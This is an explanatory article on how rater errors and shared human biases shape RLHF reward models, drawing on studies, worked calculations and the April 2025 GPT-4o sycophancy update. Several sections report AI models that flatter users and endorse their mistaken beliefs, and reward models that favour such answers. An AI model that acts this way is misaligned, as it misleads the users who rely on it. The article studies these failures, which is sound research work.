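With thumbs up or down, even shared leniency can make differences in quality harder to detect. Suppose the log-odds of a thumbs up equal the response's rating minus the rater's standard, and response A is rated one point higher than response B. A rater whose standard equals B's rating approves B 50% of the time and A 73% of the time. A rater who is three points more lenient approves B 95% of the time and A 98% of the time. The gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3, and detecting it takes far more data.

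Mixing raters with different standards distorts the estimated gap between A and B. If half the raters have a standard two points above B's level and half have one two points below it, together they approve B 50% of the time and A 61%. A reward model trained without rater identities would put A only 0.45 points above B.

People also choose whether to click at all. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart emoji. About 0.1% of messages got one, and every message without one counted as a negative example in training. Users gave hearts mostly when they were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and often to end a conversation warmly. A friendly goodbye could therefore earn a high reward whatever had come before it. The reward model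 also sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal.

Meta raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%. In a logistic model, this adds the same constant to every response's log-odds, so, like leniency, it doesn't change which response gets the higher reward.

The table gives the results for a reward model trained on ratings from many raters who are assigned responses at random. "Shrinks the signal" means that the expected gap between the labels of better and worse responses gets smaller. "Adds noise" means that this gap stays the same but takes more ratings to estimate.

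| Part of the rating | Comparisons | Scale scores | Thumbs up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency all raters share, and stereotype error | cancels | cancels | can shrink the signal |
| Differences in leniency | cancels | adds noise | shrinks the signal |
| Prompt effect | cancels | cancels within each prompt | can shrink the signal |
| Centrality | does not arise | shrinks the signal | does not arise |
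| Weak response to real differences in quality | shrinks the signal | shrinks the signal | shrinks the signal |
| Differential accuracy error | cancels if dimensions count equally | cancels if dimensions count equally | cancels if dimensions count equally |
| Idiosyncratic taste and noise | shrinks the signal | adds noise | shrinks the signal |
| Shared feature weights | becomes bias | becomes bias | becomes bias |

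With only three raters, as in the emoji study, the reward model may learn one person's taste as if it were quality.

### Random labels

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. Suppose 20% of labels are random and careful raters prefer response A over response B 80% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between A and B is the log-odds that A wins, so it falls from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(74/26) = 1.05. A still gets the higher reward, as it would with any share of random labels below 100%.

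Random labels shrink the reward gap more for clear preferences than for slight ones. With 20% random labels, the gap for a 60% preference shrinks by about 20%, from 0.41 to 0.32, while the gap for a 95% preference shrinks by 38%, from 2.94 to 1.82. Even if every careful rater prefers the same answer, the learned gap can't exceed 2.20, so a disastrous answer may score only somewhat lower than a good one.

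Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If that means 20% of labels are wrong, about 40% would have to be random, since a coin flip picks the right response half the time. The gap of 1.39 would then shrink to 0.75.

They assume that careless labels are equally likely on every pair. If raters instead overlook a particular kind of fault, the reward model can learn to rank the worse answer higher. Suppose A gives the right date for an event and B gives the wrong date in a warmer tone. The right date is worth 1.39 points and the tone 1.00. Raters who notice the wrong date prefer A 60% of the time. Raters who miss it see only the difference in tone and prefer A 27% of the time. None of these raters pick at random, but if half of them miss the wrong date, A wins 43% of comparisons and the reward model ranks B higher.

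Smaller reward gaps also weaken training. Multiplying every reward by 0.75 has the same effect on the best possible policy as making the KL penalty a third stronger, so the policy stays closer to its starting point. A developer could undo a uniform reduction by scaling the rewards back up, but random labels shrink the large gaps most.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model if reward variance is low, meaning that the responses the policy is likely to write receive similar rewards. The minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3. Halving every difference in reward cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this minimum by about 59%, though the actual slowdown can be greater.

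To test the theory, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, with all rewards put on a common scale. They used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgment to measure the true reward. One of the tested models ranked every pair correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63.

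After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately extreme. When training continued under an inaccurate reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall.

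This experiment used simulated preferences, so applying its result to human raters is an inference. If raters barely distinguish between the responses a policy usually produces, the reward model will probably learn nearly equal rewards for them, and the policy will improve slowly even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

### How training amplifies a shared preference

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. One response corrects it, and the other agrees and flatters the user. The correct response is better by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but raters add 0.8 to the other for flattery. They therefore choose the flattering response 57% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.3 higher.

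Training can make the majority much larger. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here, 1/β is the optimization strength. If both answers start out equally likely and the strength is 5, the odds of the flattering answer become e^(5 × 0.3), or about 4.5 to 1, so the policy gives that answer 82% of the time. If raters had added nothing for flattery, the policy would have given the correct answer 92% of the time.

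Constant leniency doesn't change the 82%, because the rescaling removes it. Random labels weaken the bias slightly. If 20% of labels were random, the learned gap would be −0.24 and the flattering answer would appear 77% of the time. Replacing careless raters with careful ones who have the same preference for flattery would therefore make the policy flatter users more.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved general versions of this result. Their first theorem gives the change in any behavior as a covariance, under the starting policy, between the behavior and the exponential of the reward. For a behavior that a response either shows or doesn't, it becomes

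change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate of the behavior. The average of e^(strength × reward) is m₁ among responses that show the behavior, m₀ among those that don't, and Z among all responses. In the example, p is 0.5, and if the correct answer's reward is set to zero, m₁ is 4.48, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.74. The rate rises by 32 percentage points, from 50% to 82%. A biased reward adds fewer percentage points when the starting policy almost never shows the behavior. If the policy had flattered users 2% of the time at the start, the same reward gap would have raised the rate to only 8%.

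The second theorem shows that weak optimization makes agreement with false beliefs more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if they have a lower one. Under strong optimization, a few highly rewarded responses can matter more than the average, so a developer who checks only average rewards can miss the problem. Suppose all correcting responses have a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of −0.5 and 10% have 1.5. The agreeing responses average −0.3. If they start at 50% of all responses, an optimization strength of 0.5 lowers their share to 48%, but a strength of 5 raises it to 99%.

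The third theorem covers best-of-N selection, in which a system writes N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. The change in a behavior is N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the policy's responses whose reward is no higher than the given response's. As N grows, selection puts more weight on the highest-reward responses, much as stronger training does.

Two more theorems relate the reward to how raters choose between a response that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response, averaged over all such pairs, are above zero.

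A reward model can favor correction even when raters slightly prefer the agreeing response in most pairs, if they firmly reject it in a few. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 5% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.20 in each of the nine pairs and −2.94 in the tenth, so the average log-odds are −0.11 and the reward model favors correction.

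When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit exactly, the conclusion still holds if the average log-odds are large compared with the model's errors on these pairs. Even random labels can cause a misfit. If the log-odds that A beats B and that B beats C are both 1.39, the log-odds that A beats C should be 2.77. When 20% of the labels are random, the three log-odds become 1.05, 1.05 and 1.76. The first two add up to 2.09, not 1.76, so no three rewards can match all the comparisons.

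Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 128 responses to each, instructing a model to endorse the mistake in half and correct it in the other half. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

They then applied best-of-N selection to ordinary responses. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts where the reward model had favored endorsement and less common on prompts where it had favored correction. A policy trained with proximal policy optimization also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the instruction-following model it came from.

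The theorems assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, but the best-of-N results suggest that the prediction about direction holds in practice. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this kind of bias is a feature of people's preferences and not a failure of reward modeling, but the experiments don't establish that raters caused the higher rewards for endorsement. Testing this would require showing raters the same responses, since a reward model can also make mistakes that its raters did not.

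### Errors the reward model adds

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people and reward models on the same pairs of answers. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to increase one feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. Comparing the two rewrites helps separate the feature's effect from side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the study compared four reward models with the majority verdict.

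People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Across all five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Some of this conflict reflects uncertainty in the majority vote used as the reference. On length, only about 72% of individual votes matched the majority, and the lowest possible figure with three votes is 67%. Three different raters might well have reversed some verdicts. But disagreement among raters doesn't explain why the reward models chose the longer version nearly twice as often as people did.

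The reward models' preference for list formatting looks more like an inherited one. They chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and contradicted the human majority in only 12.6%. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from their training data, structured responses were also preferred over unstructured ones 65.5% of the time.

Similar rates of choosing flattery aren't enough to show that reward models inherited their choices from people. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar or slightly lower rate. But the models disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. They often rewarded flattery where people disliked it and rejected it where people preferred it.

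Jargon is the most puzzling feature. People rejected it in nearly four out of five controlled pairs, but in the training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. The truth and bias model may explain the difference, because in it a feature's observed weight includes the feature's relation to quality. If expert answers tend to contain jargon, raters who choose them for their content also train the reward model to score jargon higher. The two responses in a controlled pair are meant to have the same content, so only the dislike of jargon should affect the choice.

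If that explanation is right, the raters could have been correct about every pair and the reward model would still have learned a bad rule. But the explanation is an inference, because the people who judged the controlled pairs did not label the training data and may have had different tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also makes it easier to notice. Their pairs were in English and covered single questions, and the researchers judged the pairs on vagueness themselves.

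Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, give a clearer example of an error that didn't come from raters. They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect answer. An older reward model favored longer answers. Several newer ones favored shorter answers, and preferred the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

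When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five reward models favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Three of them came from the same training process but started from different language models, and their rates were 43%, 24% and 31%. Because these three shared a training process, differences between raters are unlikely to explain the variation. The starting model's size or prior knowledge probably affects how much of a bias the reward model acquires.

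All five also preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge came before the correct answer instead, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Raters may share part of this bias, since people also judge confident text to be more factual than it is. But Fein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same answers, so we don't know how much of the bias is inherited from raters.

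A reward model can't inherit a rater's preference for whichever response appears first, because it scores each response separately, with no information about which came first. Reward models can have a different position bias, though. Fein and colleagues found that the reward depended on where the correct answer stood in a list of options, with differences between positions ranging from 2% to 28%.

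They also found that rewards correlated with how closely a response's wording resembled the typical output of particular language models. These correlations, positive or negative, reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Raters may have preferred the style, or the better responses in the training data may have come from models that wrote that way. As with jargon, a reward model could learn to reward the style in either case.

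### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, OpenAI had written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

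A calculation shows how an extra signal could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a correct answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and a reward based on user feedback scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. If the two weights add up to 1, the combined reward is higher for the correct answer as long as user feedback gets less than about 38% of the weight. Above that, training pushes toward flattery, although the main reward hasn't changed. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so these numbers are only an illustration.

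Users who click thumbs up or down are also judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic, because people who wrote a mistaken belief into a prompt probably hold it and may mark a correction as wrong. An independent rater is less likely to share the belief. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, but it would explain why thumbs data might favor agreement more than contractors' comparisons do.

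The checks before release had a related weakness. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it. If users tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will score better in a trial that measures their approval.

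The case is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part", called this an early assessment, and published no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs signal. It also said user feedback is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The account is consistent with a shared liking for agreement entering through user feedback, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the flattery came from that feedback.

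Meta's experiment with heart emojis isolates the effect of user feedback better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, changing only the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They assigned users to the versions at random. Compared with the version whose weight was 0, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 version 28% more. The most visible change was a more cheerful, bubbly tone. As the weight increased, scores from the helpfulness reward model fell further, and both versions trained on hearts did somewhat worse on safety. Optimizing too strongly for hearts could also produce repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

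The random assignment makes it likely that the heart reward caused the change in behavior. It doesn't show that users were worse off, since some may have preferred a cheerful chatbot for good reasons, and the loss in helpfulness was measured by another reward model, not by people. The sign-offs are easier to classify as an error because they could earn hearts without improving the answer that came before them. This is how a shared feature weight becomes a bias in the reward.

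## What reduces each kind of error

Most remedies reduce one kind of rater error and leave the others unchanged. If Meta had collected ten times as many heart emojis, it would have known more precisely which messages get hearts, but people would still have given them to friendly goodbyes. The table lists the main remedies and the errors each one reduces.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
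|---|---|---|
| Practice ratings with feedback | Poor ranking of strong and weak work | Mistakes in the scores used as feedback |
| Comparisons instead of scores | Leniency | Shared feature weights |
| More raters per response | Idiosyncratic taste and noise | Shared errors |
| A separate task for each dimension | Halo | Leniency and shared feature weights |
| Hidden checks and repeated items | Carelessness | Consistent bias |
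| Adjustment for severity | Differences in leniency | Errors in ranking |
| A length penalty in the reward | The reward for length | Rewards for other features |
| A rubric with fixed signs | Rewards for listed bad behaviors | Rewards for anything the rubric omits |

### Training raters

Psychologists have tested two main kinds of training on people who rate job performance. Rater error training warns people about patterns such as leniency and halo. Frame-of-reference training gives them a common standard and lets them practice applying it. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a frame-of-reference session that takes about 45 minutes:

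1. The trainer hands out the rating scales and reads aloud the definition of each dimension and the descriptions of the scale points.
2. The trainer discusses behaviors that illustrate different levels of each dimension.
3. The raters watch a practice video of someone who does well on some dimensions and badly on others, and they score it.
4. The group compares its scores on a whiteboard and discusses them.
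5. The trainer gives the target score for each dimension and explains it.

A session for raters of AI responses could work the same way. The trainer might define factual accuracy as whether the claims are true, regardless of how well they are worded, and show responses that deserve a 2, a 4 and a 6. The raters would then score a fluent answer with a wrong date, and the trainer would explain to anyone who gave it a 6 why the target score was 2.

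Two meta-analyses found that this training makes job ratings more accurate. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) is usually cited for an effect of 0.83 standard deviations. Its successor, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), covered more than four times as many studies and is usually cited for an effect of 0.50. At 0.50, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters.

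The gain from training depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Roch and colleagues found the largest improvements in accuracy about specific behaviors and in Borman's differential accuracy. Borman's measure is a correlation and ignores leniency, so the evidence is strongest that training helps raters rank people correctly. Developers also need correct rankings when raters compare AI outputs.

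There is less evidence on Cronbach's separate components. *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994) reported that trained raters were more accurate on Cronbach's measures. A related method, rater variability training, focuses on differences between the people being rated. In *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, this method produced the best differential elevation accuracy when the performances differed only slightly. Comparing two good responses from the same model is a similar task.

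Gorman and colleagues pooled four experiments with 471 students, of whom 302 had frame-of-reference training and 169 watched a general video about assessing performance. Everyone then rated two managers, one weak and one strong, on five dimensions and overall.

| Source of variance | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the weak and strong manager | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters' differing views of the gap between them | 13.0% | 22.8% |
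| Differences between dimensions for the same manager | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Remaining error | 25.9% | 39.3% |

Training mostly made raters better at recognizing poor work. Both groups gave the strong manager similar scores, but the control group scored the weak manager higher on five of the six ratings. If this also holds for grading AI outputs, training will help most with responses that contain serious faults and less with pairs of good responses.

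The experiment provides little evidence about halo. Differences between dimensions explained almost none of the variance in either group, and scores on different dimensions correlated about equally (0.42 with training and 0.39 without). But the target scores also differed little between dimensions, so the raters had few distinctions to find. There were also only two managers, so the result may depend on those two people.

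The control group had no practice video, so practice alone might explain the difference. Other research on such training sessions suggests that practice with feedback produces much of the benefit, while the lecture mostly makes raters agree. Agreement is worth having only if the shared standard is right. Suppose the raters' shared error on a response is 0.5 points and the variance of their personal errors is 2.25. Training cuts that variance to 1, but a mistaken target score raises the shared error to 0.8. The mean squared error of one rater falls from 2.5 to 1.64, but the mean squared error of a ten-rater average rises from 0.48 to 0.74.

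Rater error training has a poorer record than accuracy training. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. The accuracy training taught raters the scales and the behaviors to look for. It increased accuracy and reduced leniency, whereas error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. People who had both were less accurate than those who had only accuracy training. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, also found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy.

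The likely reason is that a warning about halo teaches raters to produce scores that look different. A rater who is told that high correlations between dimensions are suspicious can lower an accurate answer's clarity score even if the answer is also clear. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* found that such patterns are poor signs of inaccuracy. Telling AI raters not to give too many 7s could therefore make a good model's scores less accurate.

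Asking people to be accurate has a mixed effect. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* (2010), Biesanz and Human gave some participants a one-sentence instruction to form accurate impressions of others. Their impressions matched each person's distinctive traits better than those of participants without the instruction, but matched the average person's profile less well and were less positive.

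For people rating AI outputs, whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the format. When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, knowledge of the typical response doesn't affect the choice, so the instruction could help without that drawback. On a scale, a rater given the instruction might notice more about each answer but give scores further from the usual level. This is an inference, because the participants rated people rather than AI outputs.

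AI projects train raters in similar ways. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contractors independently scored the same five practice sessions on eight dimensions, then discussed their disagreements with a moderator before scoring 209 sessions. They agreed on how to read the rubric but had no target scores, so they could have settled on a shared mistake. The training for *MedMeta* (2026), which tests AI summaries of medical research, was closer to frame-of-reference training because raters practiced on examples that came with correct scores and highlighted justifications.

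Neither project compared trained raters with untrained ones, and there seems to be no controlled experiment on whether such training makes raters of AI responses more accurate. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study improved with practice, but that study had no comparison group either. A developer could run this experiment cheaply by training a random half of its new raters, then having all of them grade the same responses with known faults.

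### Designing the task

Having raters compare responses directly removes leniency, and assigning more raters to each response reduces the effect of personal taste and noise. Overlapping assignments let the developer estimate how severe each rater is, but don't reduce any error themselves. None of these changes removes a preference for confident wording that most raters share.

The obvious way to reduce halo is to ask about each dimension separately. The best test so far used AI graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* had six inexpensive models score 125 Brazilian essays on five dimensions, with a separate request for each dimension. It measured halo as the correlation between dimensions that remained after accounting for the essays' estimated quality and the graders' severity. Halo fell for five of the six models, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

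A developer could have different human raters score accuracy and clarity, so that one person's liking for an answer can't raise both scores, though it can still raise the one that person gives. If good writing makes every accuracy rater too generous, well-written answers will still get accuracy scores that are too high. To check whether style affects accuracy scores, changing an answer's facts while keeping its style the same is therefore a better test than looking for a lower correlation between dimensions.

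Hidden check items catch careless raters. In *LACIE* (2024), people decided whether to accept AI answers to trivia questions. Each batch of 20 answers also contained two check items with fairly obvious correct verdicts. The researchers discarded any batch with a failed check and removed the rater. Before the main task, raters had to get four easy examples right.

Two checks per batch catch most raters who guess constantly but few who guess occasionally. A person who flips a coin on every answer passes both checks 25% of the time. Someone who judges carefully but guesses on 20% of answers passes both 81% of the time. Over ten batches, that person has a 12% chance of passing them all, so the developer learns much more from a rater's record than from one batch.

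Checks in which one answer is obviously bad don't detect bias, because a rater who always prefers the longer of two plausible answers can still reject an absurd one. To detect that preference, some checks have to pair a short correct answer with a long wrong one. Otherwise the developer may keep careful raters who all have the same bias.

### Monitoring and paying raters

Liu and colleagues compared two ways to measure how often a rater is careless. In one, an expert labels some of the same pairs, and the company counts how often the rater and the expert agree. In the other, the rater unknowingly labels some pairs twice, and the company counts how often the two choices match.

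Expert checks are inefficient because careful people often disagree about which response is better. If η is the share of pairs a rater judges carefully, the expected agreement rates are

agreement with the expert = (1 + c · η) / 2

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ) · η) / 2

Here c measures how strongly the expert and careful raters lean toward the same responses, and δ is the share of pairs on which even a careful rater effectively guesses.

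Suppose careful raters and the expert each prefer the same response 80% of the time, so c is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 64.4% of the time. The company needs about 1,100 checked pairs to tell these two raters apart with a 10% chance of error in each direction. With repeated pairs and a δ of 0.1, the rates are 95% and 86%, and the company needs only about 65 repeats.

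Liu and colleagues found something similar in real preference data. For three of four datasets, even an ideal inspector who knew what share of people preferred each response would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater. They note that a company able to pay experts for that many checks could have them label the data instead.

The advantage of repeated pairs depends on careful raters being consistent. In the three-day test described earlier, ten people repeated their choices only 68% of the time. If they were all judging carefully, 1 − δ would be 0.36, the same as c in the example, and the company would again need about 1,100 pairs. Repeats, like expert checks, therefore work best on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

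A rater can also be consistently wrong. Someone who always picks the longer response scores perfectly on consistency. So does someone who always picks the response on the left, unless the company swaps the order the second time. Comparing the ratings with an expert's can expose both habits if the expert doesn't share them.

A company that can measure carelessness can pay raters to avoid it. Liu and colleagues compared a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. For each scheme, they calculated how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it observed effort perfectly. With n checked pairs, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for pay that rises with quality and 1/√(n log n) for the bonus, so four times as many checks cut the first to about a quarter and the second to slightly less than half.

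This result comes from a mathematical model in which raters choose how much effort to make and either rate carefully or guess at random. It doesn't cover raters who work out what earns the bonus. If pay depends on consistency, they can easily earn it by always choosing the longer response. Raters paid to match an expert have a reason to predict the expert's taste and suppress their own judgment. Raters who would have made different errors could then make the same ones.

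### Correcting the ratings or the reward

After collecting ratings, a developer can use the many-facet Rasch model to estimate each rater's severity and subtract it from their scores. This doesn't improve comparisons, where severity has already canceled out. Shared feature weights need a different correction, and developers most often correct for length.

The simplest method removes all of the relation between reward and length, which can remove too much. In the truth and bias example, the rater's scores rise by 0.5 points per standard deviation of length, but only 0.3 points of that is bias. The other 0.2 points reflect that longer responses in that example are better. If the developer subtracts the full 0.5, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good one scores 0.2 points lower. This kind of overcorrection may explain why the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues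 tested preferred short answers.

Even a correction of the right size can have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that when a developer stops rewarding one feature, training can push the policy toward another feature that the reward model still overvalues. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a long, careful answer and 0.8 to a short, confident, wrong one. If both are equally likely at first and the optimization strength is 5, the policy gives the careful answer 73% of the time. A length penalty that subtracts 0.5 from the careful answer's reward reduces this to 18%, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

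To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
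| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, and the experiment detected no change in sycophancy. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

The cause of the lower accuracy is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already prefer confident text. But hedges also take up tokens, so a length penalty might lead a policy to drop them even without a reward for confidence. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact. The rise in confidence was small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. A developer who measured only length would have considered the correction a success.

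Other features, such as sycophancy, may be linked to length in the same way. Eight models responded to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and Reddit users had judged all of these people at fault. Among the 14,375 responses, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter after adjustment for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic responses, although sycophancy didn't detectably change in the training experiment.

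A standard test set can't reveal this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a switch to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on a fixed set of responses, even if the tester knows each response's true quality. The difference appears only in the responses the policy produces after training on the corrected reward. They show that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other suspect features in those new responses.

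A survey of 30 published attempts to correct biases found that none reported all of this evidence. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve reported that it rose but didn't track the other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure true quality in the trained policy. One correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole test set, but among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter ones. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt are the ones that matter in training, so developers should check for length bias within prompts.

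### Rubrics with fixed signs

A developer can also limit which features the reward model can learn. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to turn Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scored each response on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores.

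The researchers fitted the weights to AI models' rankings of responses. In one version they also fixed the signs, so that a desirable behavior couldn't have a negative weight or an undesirable one a positive weight. In the lens model's terms, the developer decides which features may count and in which direction, and the rankings determine only the size of the weights.

Fixing the signs of the weights would have prevented an error in the version without fixed signs. There, the weight fitted to rankings by Google's Gemma 3 was positive for sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it and Gemma 3 had that guidance when it made the rankings. The researchers could see this preference, which would be hard to find in an ordinary reward model, and replace it with a penalty. After training, the trained model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

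The sycophancy criterion also does not treat all agreement as flattery. The judge compares the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and gives a high sycophancy score if the substance differs. A model that agrees because the user is right should give the same answer in both cases.

In a second experiment, Gaebler and colleagues biased the preference labels increasingly toward jobs that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as the bias grew, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. Fixing the signs made no visible difference. The protection came from the rubric, which had a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefited.

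A fixed sign does less than a penalty because, if the labels favor flattery, the constraint can reduce flattery's weight to zero but won't make it negative. The preference may then show up in the weight of a related criterion, such as warmth, which is the kind of switch that Lamparth and colleagues describe. The AI judge that scores the criteria can also make mistakes, but the policy in these experiments had little opportunity to exploit them because it learned from the best of a fixed set of responses. Because the weights came from AI feedback, the results don't show how well the method would filter errors out of human ratings.

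Criteria can also differ in how much they reveal about quality. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) estimate how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones, then find the overall quality that best explains a response's pattern of passes and failures. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy on this estimate instead of a sum of points raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points. The method reduces the influence of uninformative criteria, but it assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. If the judge favors confident answers on most of them, the method will count confidence as quality.

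### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges don't get tired, and they can score every response. *LLM Judges as Raters* is the most thorough audit of their errors. It fixed its main hypotheses and analyses in advance, then had 12 models from four providers score 977 Brazilian essays three times each. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 essays in English. The newest Claude models tested were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so current models may behave differently.

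Severity was the largest rater effect. The most lenient and most severe models differed by 219 points on the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale. The models' correlations with the human scores didn't reflect this gap and all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. This compares the extremes of 11 models with one pair of people, but the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the pair.

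AI judges were also strict when rating hate speech. Sachdeva and Boudol placed language models on a scale based on human ratings, and every model flagged comments more readily than the median person did. Models from the same provider could differ widely, so a developer can't assume that a new judge will be as strict as the one it replaces.

New versions of a model scored the same essays differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The other three version changes shifted scores by −71, +45 and −19 points. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years could mistake the 133-point drop for a decline in its students' writing.

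Repeated calls to the same model average out its random variation, but not its severity or its tendency to score particular essays unusually high or low. One or two calls were enough for a stable score, which could still be far from the human one. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best model had a larger error than a second trained person.

The audit didn't settle whether AI judges show more halo than people. The planned comparison suggested that they might, but the models and the people scored different essays. When the models and two trained raters scored the same essays on the same dimensions, no model showed more halo than the rater who showed the most. The author considers the question open, partly because the second analysis came after the first result was known.

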